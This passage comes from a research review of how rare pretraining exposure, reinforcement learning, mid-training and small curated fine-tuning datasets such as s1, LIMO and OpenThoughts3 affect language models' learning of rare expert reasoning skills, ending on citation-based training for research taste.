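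On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning made the first attempt more reliable but didn't increase the share that the model solved within 128 attempts (pass@128). This matches what Yue and colleagues found with ordinary models. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both at that depth and at 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage of training had included. The largest gain was 42%.

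Training worked poorly when the problems were too easy or too hard. On problems with 17 to 20 operations, the reward soon stopped rising, probably because the model rarely solved a problem in any of its six attempts. Zhang and colleagues call the useful range of difficulty the model's "edge of competence" and suggest making the training problems harder as the model improves.

Including easier problems in training can help a model learn hard ones. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) used a similar set-up and found that learning failed when every training problem was hard but worked when the mixture included simple ones. According to *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), the same approach let a model learn a path-finding task on branching graphs that its base model had never solved. A program can generate easier path-finding problems, but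 how to design a graded series of exercises in choosing experiments is much less clear.

### One per cent of a rare context

The experiment closest to a rare expert field used zoo problems as the common context and school problems as the rare one. The pretraining text contained zoo problems of every depth up to 20 operations, but only the simplest school problems, which had two operations. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of school problems in that text, then gave every model the same reinforcement learning on problems of all depths, half about zoos and half about schools.

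| School problems in pretraining | Approximate tokens | School problems after reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | No transfer |
| 0.1% | 10 million | No transfer |
| 1% | 100 million | Strong results, even with 20 operations |
| 10% | 1 billion | Strong results, even with 20 operations |

With enough exposure, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 by up to 60%. The model had learned from the zoo problems how to chain many operations together, and from the simple school problems how the same operations look in a story about schools. Reinforcement learning combined these two skills. Below the threshold, reinforcement learning on about 100,000 school problems made no difference, because the model produced too few correct solutions to reinforce.

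The failure at 0% is less striking than it sounds, because that model's training text was only about zoos and did not include the words in a school problem. An expert field has some vocabulary of its own, but most of its words and many of its arguments also appear elsewhere.

The model also needed reinforcement learning on problems from the rare context. In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues kept school problems at 1% of the pretraining data and varied their share of the reinforcement learning data. Performance on school problems hardly improved when that share was 0% or 1%. At 10%, or about 20,000 problems, pass@128 rose by more than 76 points, and larger shares added little.

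### A tenth of the data, with complete problems

A result in the paper's appendix qualifies the 1% threshold. Zhang and colleagues pretrained another model with only 0.1% school problems, but this time the school problems had anywhere from 2 to 20 operations. The model did well on school problems after reinforcement learning, even when the reinforcement learning included none.

A likely explanation is that a simple problem shows the words of the new context in one short calculation, while a deep problem also shows how they fit into a long argument. Only the first model had to learn that connection during reinforcement learning, because the second had already been trained on examples of it. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation. Its models developed better strategies when their pretraining text chained several simplifying steps together.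 A control with roughly the same share of such steps, but not the same chaining, did not reproduce the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues advise developers to cover basic knowledge and skills at a density of around 1% rather than strive for complex examples. But in their experiment, a tenth as much text was enough when it contained complex examples. In an expert field, definitions and standard facts are most like the simple problems, and expert reasoning traces most like the complex ones. If the result carries over, a few complete traces could help much more than the same amount of introductory material.

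### How reinforcement learning amplifies a rare demonstration

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why a little exposure can be enough. The theory assumes that the pretraining text contains correct, detailed demonstrations of a task, even if they are rare.

Their main example is parity. The input is a list of numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is their product. Most training examples give only the answer, but a share p also show the running product. For the list −1, 1, −1, −1, a short example gives −1, and a long one gives −1, −1, 1, −1.

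With 50 numbers, a model practically cannot learn from the short examples, because changing any one number reverses the answer. The long examples are easy to learn from, since each step only multiplies the previous result by one more number. After pretraining, the model therefore writes a correct long answer with probability p. The rest of the time it writes a short answer, a guess that is right half the time.

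Suppose the next stage of training keeps only the correct answers and trains the model on those. Long answers made up p of all the attempts, and correct short ones made up (1 − p)/2, so the new share of long answers is

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

This doubles the odds of a long answer, p/(1 − p), in every round. If 1% of answers are long at the start, the share rises to 2.0%, 3.9%, 7.5%, 13.9%, 24.4% and then 39.3% over six rounds.

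If the model always picks the most likely next token, performance jumps when p, the share of long answers, passes one third. A long answer starts by repeating the first number in the list, and half of the short answers start with the same number by chance. Once the model has written that number, continuing is more likely than stopping if p > (1 − p)/2, which means p > 1/3. Above that threshold, the model always writes the long answer and gets it right.

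Small transformers behaved as the theory predicts. When long examples made up 25% of the training data, a model was still no better than chance after more than 10 million training sequences, but a few rounds of reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to 100%. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with worked solutions for only 5% of them. With imitation alone, its accuracy levelled off below that of a model that had seen every solution, but reinforcement learning quickly closed the gap.

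They prove, for a simplified model, that the method stays efficient as the list gets longer unless the share of demonstrations shrinks exponentially. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) describes a similar boundary that depends on the base model. The amount of training needed is manageable if the base model has a reasonable chance of answering correctly, given the answer's length, but that amount may grow exponentially if the model does little better than random tokens.

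All this depends on the reward favouring the rare behaviour. Each round multiplies the odds of a behaviour by its success rate divided by that of the alternative. In the parity task the success rates are 1 and 1/2, so the odds double. Suppose instead that 1% of a model's philosophical arguments are careful and the rest are glib, and that a judge approves 60% of the careful ones and 55% of the glib ones. Getting from 1% to one third would then take 45 rounds instead of six. If the judge approves glib arguments slightly more often, the careful ones gradually disappear. The theory therefore gives good reason for optimism about rare skills whose results are easy to check, but little about those whose results are hard to check.

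### Counting successes instead of percentages

The theory describes average behaviour, but a rare success may never occur in a real training run. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using a simple game that resembles the biologist's decision to abandon her experiment. The player has a locked chest, a key and a hammer. On most chests, the key jams one time in five. On a few, the lock has changed and only the hammer works. In the cases the researchers tested, switching to the hammer is the better choice after two failures with the key.

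They trained models, most of them with about 11 million parameters, on 9 million recorded games and varied how often the games showed that switch. When it occurred in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 out of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned it. When it occurred in 1 of 232 or less often, none of 90 runs did. Training made the switch rarer, because the key still won most games.

But this wasn't a fixed limit. With four to eight times as much reinforcement learning, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions. The best predictor of success was the number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. If each attempt does so with probability q, and there are M groups of N attempts, the expected number is

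M × (1 − (1 − q)^N)

A run with about 10 successful groups had a 10% chance of learning the switch. The chance rose to 50% with 35 successful groups and 90% with 80. A standard run has 25,600 groups of four attempts, so 35 successful groups is one winning switch in about 2,900 attempts.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues stress that the figure of 35 is specific to their game and training recipe, but the broader point probably applies elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues gave the models with 0.1% and 1% exposure the same amount of reinforcement learning, so the 0.1% model might have succeeded with more. A percentage of the pretraining text can't serve as a threshold by itself, because the amount of reinforcement learning that follows also matters.

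More practice is cheap for a game that takes seconds. For a month-long experiment, one success in 2,900 attempts is as good as none.

### Parts that a model cannot yet combine

Having all the components of a skill may not be enough either. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught two operations on five-digit strings to three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134.

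After learning the operations separately, all three models performed each one almost perfectly. But none solved any of 150 test problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning did not improve two of the models. The third, Google's Gemma, went from solving none on its first attempts to solving 48%. Gemma could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems before reinforcement learning began.

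Qu then showed the models 100 examples of combined operations, after which reinforcement learning brought first-attempt accuracy to between 31% and 98%, depending on the model. With 300 examples, accuracy reached 87% to 99%. This is a good case for small-scale curation, since the examples only had to make success common enough for reinforcement learning to teach the rest of the skill.

The result also explains why simple school problems were enough in the experiment with zoos and schools. The model had already learned how to combine operations from the zoo problems. If experts in a field combine considerations in an unusual way, there might not be a common counterpart from which a model could learn to do the same.

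### What mid-training adds

Mid-training is a natural place to add such examples. Zhang and colleagues tested mid-training by splitting a fixed amount of computation between reinforcement learning and further next-token prediction on worked solutions, mostly to problems with 11 to 14 operations.

They compared the computation each method needs by counting arithmetic operations. Learning from one token of text takes about 6 operations per parameter. A token in reinforcement learning takes about 10, because the model also has to generate the attempt and the program has to compare the model with a reference copy. With six attempts of up to 2,048 tokens each, one reinforcement learning problem takes as much computation as up to about 20,000 tokens of text.

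On problems with 11 to 14 operations, spending 80% of the computation on mid-training gave the best first attempts. On problems with 15 to 20, spending 80% on reinforcement learning worked better. A combination of the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on these hardest problems, but at larger budgets reinforcement learning alone achieved the highest pass@128 on them. Mid-training therefore helped when computation was limited but was not necessary, at least for a base model that could already solve some of the training problems.

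Mid-training may matter more for a model without that foothold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the typical size of mid-training as 100 to 500 billion tokens. It also describes a project called OctoThinker, in which the same reinforcement learning worked well on Qwen but failed on Llama. Zhang and colleagues report that Llama models reached results similar to Qwen's after the project's researchers mid-trained them on structured reasoning. Gandhi and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning worked well on Qwen but not on Llama when they used number puzzles.

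This material doesn't always have to come from experts. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) first trained a model on its own solutions, which used 16 different strategies. This raised average pass@64 after reinforcement learning from 44.2% to 48.1%. On the 2025 AIME, training on 64 strategies raised it from 16.9% to 23.3%. The gains are useful but modest, and a model can only write examples of strategies it can already carry out.

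Another method tries to fill in reasoning that writers left out. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) mid-trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on text with added thoughts, and also had it practise thinking before predicting how a passage continued. Both steps improved the results of later reinforcement learning. The method is attractive for unwritten expertise because a finished paper gives some evidence of the thinking behind it. But many different thoughts could lead to the same sentence, and the biologist's paper contains no evidence of the experiment she abandoned.

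### Skills missing after pretraining

Some researchers think mid-training is already too late for basic reasoning skills. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) describes 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of high-quality web text. One test gave the birth years of three people, then listed three more people, each described as born in the same year as a named person from the first group. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group without writing down any intermediate steps.

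This takes two steps, or hops, because the model must find the matching person and then that person's year. After 1 trillion tokens, models with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters scored close to the 33.3% expected from random guessing among the three years. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. All the models scored almost perfectly when the text stated the year directly and there was no distracting text.

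Allen-Zhu argues that such gaps are hard to close later, based on earlier experiments in the same series. A model trained only on error-free maths solutions couldn't correct its own mistakes. Fine-tuning that changed few of its parameters didn't teach it to, because the skill needed larger changes. Fine-tuning the whole model also failed unless it lasted about as long as pretraining. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends mixing reasoning examples into pretraining early, and including simple two-hop ones well before the first trillion tokens.

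This seems to conflict with Gandhi and colleagues' result, in which a small Llama model learned to backtrack from only 8.3 million tokens of selected text. The difference may be that Llama had already been trained on plenty of ordinary web pages in which people notice mistakes and start again. Llama therefore had the habit, though rarely showed it, whereas the training data for the model in Allen-Zhu's series contained no examples of it. If so, a little late training can strengthen a skill that a model rarely shows, but may not be enough to create one it lacks.

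The birth-year result gives some support to scaling, because the largest transformers started to acquire the skill from general text. The recommendation to add examples early is plausible but less well tested, since none of the 64 runs did this. The test is also stricter than most real uses, because a model that can write out its reasoning can turn a two-hop question into two easy ones. Writing out the steps helps less with judgements that experts themselves can't break into steps.

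### From one per cent to a real field

No expert field comes close to 1% of a web corpus. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 1% is 150 billion, more than ten times Wikipedia's share. The middle estimate for a small field, from the section on planted tasks, was 2.5 million tokens of visible reasoning. If the share of the text is what matters, such a field falls short by a factor of 60,000.

But the experiment doesn't show whether the share of the training data or the number of tokens matters, because every model trained on the same 10 billion tokens. 1% of that was 100 million tokens, only 40 times the middle estimate of a small field's text. The full-depth school problems took up about 10 million tokens, or four times the estimate. A small field therefore has almost enough text if the number of tokens matters, but nowhere near enough if the share does.

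The comparison also depends on model size. Common tasks overwrite rare ones more easily in small models, and Zhang's models were tiny by current standards. Gu and colleagues found that the lowest frequency at which a model learned a biography fell as 1/N^1.15, where N is the number of parameters. If the 1% threshold fell as fast, a model with a trillion parameters would need a share of about 2.5 × 10^-7, close to the middle estimate of 1.7 × 10^-7. This extrapolation is unreliable because it extends the trend so far and takes it from a different task, but it suggests that 1% is a poor guide to the largest models.

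The rest of the corpus also differs. In Zhang's experiments, the other 99% contained the same arithmetic in another setting, while web text is much more varied. Web text has a great deal of general argument that could help a model reason about philosophy, but perhaps nothing that shows how much weight a good philosopher gives a particular objection.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tests this on more realistic text. Reinforcement learning improved a 1-billion-parameter model's performance on GSM8K after as few as 4 billion tokens of pretraining. On harder problems, the success of reinforcement learning depended more on the composition of the pretraining data than on the size of the model. This favours curation over scale, though again only for mathematics.

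All of these experiments also relied on automatic checking. Zhang and colleagues found that rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers improved first attempts on the hardest problems by another 4–5%, but they could check the steps automatically because their program had generated the graph and had a record of every step. Even if a philosopher's few papers gave a model enough to start from, the model would still need practice. For schools, that meant six attempts at each of about 20,000 problems, or 120,000 solutions to mark. At ten minutes per solution, marking them would take a philosopher about ten years of full-time work.

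## What small curated datasets do

People could train a model on a few excellent examples of expert work, instead of marking its attempts, and hope that it generalizes. This works surprisingly well in mathematics, where about a thousand worked solutions can turn an ordinary chat model into a strong solver of competition problems. It is less clear whether the examples teach the model to reason or bring out reasoning that it had already learned in pretraining.

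The idea became popular in 2023 with LIMA, a model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. That was enough for it to follow particular formats and handle tasks the examples didn't include. Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis," that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining and later training mostly teaches it how to present them. A helpful style is much easier to learn than the ability to solve olympiad problems, so in early 2025 two teams tested the same approach on reasoning.

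### Choosing a thousand problems

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, started with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Just over half were mathematics problems from websites, and the rest included science olympiads, law-school admission tests and crosswords. They cut the collection to 1,000 in three steps:

1. They removed questions with technical or formatting faults, which left 51,581.
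2. They removed every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already answer, which left 24,496.
3. They sorted the rest by subject, then repeatedly picked a subject at random and a question from it, favouring questions with long solutions.

In addition, 384 of the final questions skipped the last two steps because they came from sources the researchers trusted.

Google's Gemini, not human experts, wrote the solutions in the training set, including the reasoning that led to each answer. The collection contained 182 probability questions from Stanford's PhD qualifying exams, which came with handwritten solutions, but even for these the researchers trained on Gemini's version. A grader model judged only 53.6% of the final 1,000 solutions correct. The researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning more than the answers.

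In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) were even more selective. They started with tens of millions of mathematics problems and dropped those that a small mathematics model solved within four attempts. They then had a stronger reasoning model try each remaining problem 32 times, and kept the 2,125 that it solved only one to three times. Three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, wrote the solutions.

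The LIMO researchers read these solutions together to identify what the good ones had in common, then turned their impressions into a scoring formula. Length counted for 30% of a solution's score, words such as "check" for 20%, tentative words such as "perhaps" for 25%, and connecting words such as "therefore" for 25%. The 800 solutions with the highest scores became the training set. The formula is a crude measure of quality, since a solution can contain all these words and still make no sense.

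Both teams fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters. For s1 this took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions on which experts with PhDs in the relevant fields scored 69.7%.

| | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, as tested by the s1 team | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
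| After 1,000 s1 examples | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen, as tested by the LIMO team | 16.5% | 79.4% | 48.0% |
| After 800 LIMO examples | 63.3% | 95.6% | 70.7% |

The two teams got different scores for the same starting model because they tested it differently, so it is safest to compare scores within each team. The gains are large in both cases. LIMO's examples were all mathematics, but they also helped with science questions, which suggests that the model learned a general way of working as well as more mathematics.

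Muennighoff and colleagues got a further gain without any training. When the model was about to end its reasoning, they blocked the end marker and added "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then reread the word after "Wait" and found the third. Doing this several times per problem raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%. Adding "Wait" doesn't teach the model any mathematics, so this part of the improvement is clearly elicitation.

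### How much the selection matters

To test their selection, Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same model on other sets drawn from their collection.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 examples spread evenly over subjects | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| The selected 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
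| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

The selected set did best among these sets of 1,000, but it beat the random set by only four of the AIME's 30 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for that lead runs from about 3 to 27 percentage points. On MATH500, the random examples produced nearly three quarters of the gain. They also included Gemini's full reasoning, so even the random set consisted of a thousand long demonstrations from a strong model.

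Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 processor-hours, compared with 7 for the 1,000-example set, and the resulting model solved one more AIME problem. The confidence interval for that difference runs from 13 percentage points worse to 20 points better. The experiment therefore shows that training on 1,000 examples uses compute far more efficiently, but it can't rule out a substantial benefit from more examples.

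Ye and colleagues varied the quality of solutions and the difficulty of questions, but they didn't compare their 800 examples with a random sample from the same pool. Given the same 500 questions, a model learned more from solutions that scored higher on their quality formula. In another test, training on harder questions raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 16 points, to 51.5%. But the hardest set consisted of earlier AIME problems, so it also resembled the test more closely.

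Who writes the solutions may matter as much as which questions they answer. When the s1 team later replaced Gemini's solutions to the same 1,000 questions with DeepSeek-R1's, accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Solutions by Claude 3.7 worked less well than R1's. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples scored about the same, at 49.6%. An earlier version of LIMO, trained on 817 examples, scored 44.6%, according to the project page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025). On the 2024 exam, though, DeepSeek reported 72.6% for its model, well ahead of all the models trained on small datasets.

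### A million examples

In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026) built a large dataset instead of a small one. They ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a training set, most with 31,600 examples, and used the results to create OpenThoughts3, which has 1.2 million. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller relative of the model behind s1 and LIMO.

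As OpenThoughts3 grew from about a thousand examples to more than a million, scores kept rising on the 2025 AIME, GPQA Diamond and the programming test LiveCodeBench. With all 1.2 million examples, accuracy rose from 8.0% to 53.3% on the 2025 AIME and from 16.3% to 51.7% on LiveCodeBench. Guha and colleagues also trained the same small model on LIMO and on s1.1, the version of s1 with R1's solutions. OpenThoughts3 did better than the existing datasets at both small and large sizes.

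This comparison is slightly biased against the small datasets because the s1 team had removed every question that a 32-billion-parameter model could solve, and the remaining questions may have been too hard for a 7-billion-parameter model. Still, it shows that a small model can learn more from demonstrations than a thousand examples provide.

The experiments also show which choices made a difference:

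| Choice | What worked |
| --- | --- |
| Sources of questions | One or two good ones. The best two sources of programming questions gave an average score of 41.3, and the best 16 gave 36.4. |
| Selecting questions | Questions that a model rated difficult or answered at length. This beat random selection by 4 points for mathematics and 6 for programming. |
| Answers per question | Sixteen different answers to each of about 2,000 questions worked about as well as one answer to each of 31,600. |
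| Removing wrong answers | No clear benefit. |
| Model that writes the answers | QwQ-32B, although it scores lower than DeepSeek-R1 on several of the tests. |

The first result may reflect differences in quality more than in diversity, since the sixteenth-best source is worse than the first. The result on repeated answers is encouraging for small fields, because the 1.2 million examples came from only about 75,000 questions. A field with few good questions could still produce a fairly large dataset if it had enough good answers to each.

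The best performer here was not the best teacher. Similarly, teachers with more advanced mathematical knowledge could be worse at predicting what students find hard. A team that commissions demonstrations should therefore test whether a model learns from them rather than rely on the writer's reputation.

Wrong answers in the training data also do surprisingly little harm. Nearly half of s1's solutions were wrong, removing errors did not improve OpenThoughts3, and Gandhi and colleagues found that a model learned to check its work equally well from wrong and correct solutions. The examples seem to teach habits, such as trying another approach, while the model's mathematical knowledge comes from elsewhere. In expert judgement, the model may lack the content itself. A model trained on a philosopher's mistaken verdicts might then learn the mistakes along with the philosopher's manner.

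### Why large models need fewer examples

After training on the same 800 LIMO examples, larger models scored much higher than a small one. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters solved 2.5% of the 2024 AIME problems, while the versions with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters solved 63.3% and 68.3%.

More data can make up for a smaller model. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on OpenThoughts3 scored 69.0% on the same exam, about the same as the 72-billion-parameter model trained on LIMO. The smaller model had about a tenth of the parameters but used 1,500 times as many examples. The two teams ran their tests separately and used different solutions, so the comparison gives only a rough sense of how much extra data can offset a smaller model.

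*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models on as few as 29 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The 32-billion-parameter model gained a substantial part of the reasoning performance that expensive reinforcement learning usually provides. The models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters became better at predicting R1 solutions they hadn't seen, but their own problem-solving improved only slightly or got worse.

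Perhaps the large model did better simply because it had more parameters to adjust. To test this, the researchers used an adapter, a small add-on that they trained while the original parameters stayed fixed. Each layer of a network multiplies its input x by large matrices of parameters. For a matrix W, a low-rank adapter changes the output from Wx to

Wx + B(Ax)

where A has r rows, B has r columns, and r is called the rank. At rank 1, A is a single row and B a single column, so Ax is just one number. The adapter can then only measure one feature of the input and add one fixed pattern to the output in proportion. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it has 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million.

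A rank-1 adapter still improved the 32-billion-parameter model substantially, with only about 10 million trainable parameters, or 0.03% of the model's total. That is far fewer than even the smallest model contains. Such a small change has little room for a new method of reasoning, so it more plausibly makes the model use methods it already has.

Small models seem to need larger changes. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti used reinforcement learning to train models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on a single GPU for less than a day. They found that rank-8 adapters consistently failed.

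Comparing models of different sizes can't show whether the large model already had the skill, because larger models may also learn new things from fewer examples. A better test is to compare models of the same size. Ye and colleagues trained two models on the LIMO examples, Qwen1.5 and the newer Qwen2.5, both with 32 billion parameters and the same architecture. Qwen1.5, whose pretraining data included less high-quality mathematics and code, scored 9.2% on the AIME, against 63.3% for Qwen2.5. Most of that difference must come from what the models had learned before.

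The s1 team likewise believes that fine-tuning "just activates" an ability from pretraining. They also had the original Qwen model answer each question 64 times and took its most common answer, but it still scored below s1. This doesn't show that the original model lacked the ability, because a majority vote discards a correct answer that appears only once or twice, while pass@64 would count it. The pass@k tests by Yue and colleagues suggest that training on R1's solutions can teach a model something new, though a few dozen solutions may not be enough.

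*Input-Time Scaling* (2025) compared LIMO with examples from an earlier OpenThoughts dataset, which its researchers considered lower quality. LIMO had a clear advantage on MATH500 in a 3-billion-parameter model, but the advantage shrank in more capable models. If that trend continues, careful selection will matter less for skills that strong models already have.

### Counting rare solution methods

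A thousand examples may bring out the common ways of solving problems but leave out the rare ones. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked into this in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, while testing the popular belief that a model trained by reinforcement gets better at new kinds of problem, while one that imitates examples mostly memorises them. The researchers suspected that earlier comparisons had given imitation too little data.

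Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, then tested it on 12 sets of questions about science, planning, common sense and other subjects. In reinforcement learning, the model made eight attempts at each problem. For imitation, they used varying numbers of solutions from the model trained with reinforcement learning.

| Training | Solutions | Average on the 12 tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
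| None | – | 33.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | About 138,000 attempts | 43.8 |
| Imitation, one correct solution per problem | About 14,500 | 38.7 |
| Imitation, as many attempts as in reinforcement learning | About 138,000 | 43.7 |
| The same, with 10% from a stronger model | About 138,000 | 44.4 |

Including about 98,000 wrong solutions in the larger sets again helped. Imitation caught up with reinforcement learning once it had as much data. The claim that imitation can do better than reinforcement learning rests on a lead of 0.6 points, which is hardly more than the margin of error, and the researchers trained each model only once. The best examples also came mostly from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't mean developers can skip that stage.

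Training on more different solutions worked better than training for longer on fewer. When Hou and colleagues repeated a smaller set of solutions, using about the same amount of computation, general performance fell.

To find out what the additional solutions contributed, they counted methods:

1. They built training sets with one, two, four or eight solutions per problem.
2. Another model, Qwen3-32B, labelled every solution with the methods it used, and could give several labels to one solution.
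3. The researchers merged similar labels into a list of 138 methods, such as the pigeonhole principle, generating functions and parity arguments.
4. They called a method "covered" if it appeared at least 100 times in a training set, and called the bottom 20% by frequency "tail" methods.

A few methods appeared very often, while many hardly ever appeared. Larger training sets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on new questions and answered more of those questions correctly.

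Part of this follows from how coverage is defined. A method that appears in one solution in 500 turns up about 30 times in 15,000 solutions and about 280 times in 138,000, so it counts as covered only in the larger set even though it is equally rare in both. The definition may still be reasonable, since a model may well need a certain number of examples of each method. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also found that the number of successes mattered more than their share.

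To test the cause more directly, Hou and colleagues built a training set from solutions that used only the more common methods. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the model trained on it used rare methods 455 times and got 40 of those answers right. A model whose training set included rare methods used them 550 times and got 108 right.

Training on rare methods therefore seems to encourage a model to use them, but it is less certain that the methods solved the extra problems. Their use rose by only a fifth while successes more than doubled, so the second model must also have improved in some other way, possibly in how it formatted its answers. In an earlier comparison, a model trained to imitate the stronger Qwen3-14B scored about 1% on MMLU-Pro, although guessing among ten options would give 10%. It probably didn't present its answers in the form the scoring program expected.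 That test and a close variant account for about 70% of the gap between this model and the one trained with reinforcement learning.

Hou and colleagues also give a theory for a very simple network and questions with K correct methods each. Imitation learns to use each method as often as it appears in the examples. They prove that imitation generalises to methods whose share of the examples is at least 1/log K, but gets at most half the test questions right when these depend on methods with a share of 1/K or less. Reinforcement learning rewards every correct method equally, so in their model it learns all of them. But their calculation averages over all possible answers, so a rare success always counts. In the game with the locked chest, training relied on actual attempts and often made a rare but useful move even rarer.

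The methods that could be named in step 3 all have standard names, and most have chapters in textbooks. They were rare in the fine-tuning data but would have appeared many times in pretraining. The biologist's sense that a curve looks odd has no name, so a labelling model couldn't label it, and nobody could use the labels to check whether a dataset covers it.

### When there is little to bring out

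The quantity of text isn't the main obstacle for a small expert field. The s1 examples contain 4.7 million tokens, about twice the middle estimate of 2.5 million tokens of visible reasoning for such a field. If the 29 solutions in the workshop study were as long on average as the s1 examples, they total about 136,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, which a few experts could write in a year.

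A small field has far less pretraining data than mathematics. Ye and colleagues estimate that the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3 included 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning data, about 1.5 million times the estimate for the small field. A thousand examples work in mathematics because they build on that pretraining. Their success is therefore evidence about the base model at least as much as about the examples, and it doesn't show that a thousand examples would teach a skill that pretraining had left out.

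Zitong Yang, one of the two lead researchers on s1, is aware of this limit. Yang's later thesis on how models could keep improving after pretraining, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), describes acquiring new knowledge from small, specialised collections of text as "highly data-inefficient". Yang proposes having a model expand the collection into a larger and more varied one, but, like paraphrasing, this can't supply judgements that the writers left out.

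Even training on the 1.2 million examples in OpenThoughts3 doesn't improve a model's score on every test. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, the model's score fell slightly after training, from 12.7% to 10.2%. A model with 7 billion parameters probably stores too few facts to answer these questions, and better reasoning habits don't supply the missing ones.

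The methods for choosing examples also depend on answer keys. Selecting examples for s1 required knowing which questions Qwen got wrong, and selecting them for LIMO required counting correct solutions out of 32. Without a key, somebody would have to judge which examples are difficult and which are good. Counting words like "perhaps" would be a poor substitute for that judgment, since philosophers can hedge often and still miss the faulty premise.

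Nearly all this evidence comes from mathematics, programming and science questions with definite answers. Judge models fine-tuned to rate arguments, and data that companies buy from experts, are closer to the skills in question. A team could investigate such a skill by fine-tuning models of several sizes on a few hundred expert examples. If the larger models improved sharply and the smaller ones did not, the skill would probably be latent in the larger ones, and a small dataset might be enough for them. If none improved, the team would still need to find out whether the examples were poor or the skill was missing.

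## Research taste

Research taste is the ability to judge which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are in. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) describes it as the intuition that guides researchers through open-ended decisions with no obvious way to find the right answer. Researchers use it to choose problems, design experiments and interpret results.

People learn research taste slowly because feedback is scarce and noisy. Testing an idea often takes months, as the AI researcher Chris Olah notes in *Research Taste Exercises*, so a researcher gets results only a few times a year. Good ideas can also fail through bad luck or poor execution. Suppose an average researcher's projects succeed 30% of the time and a better researcher's succeed 40%. It takes about 84 projects for that gap to reach twice the standard error, or 21 years at four projects a year.

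Reinforcement learning needs far more feedback than that, so researchers have looked for faster substitutes. They have tried citation counts, journal prestige, experts' preferences, and experiments small enough to finish within hours.

### Predicting citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million preprints posted up to the end of 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and about the same time, but one had significantly more citations. A model was given both titles and abstracts, reasoned in writing, and predicted which paper had more citations.

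This provides correct answers to a question of judgement, so Tong and colleagues could use the same reinforcement learning algorithm as DeepSeek-R1 and reward correct picks. They call the resulting model Scientific Judge.

They tested it on 1,000 new pairs. Models often favour whichever option comes first, so each model saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero.

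| Model | Before citation training | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 28.0% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 50.2% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 58.2% | 79.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 63.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 81.6% | – |

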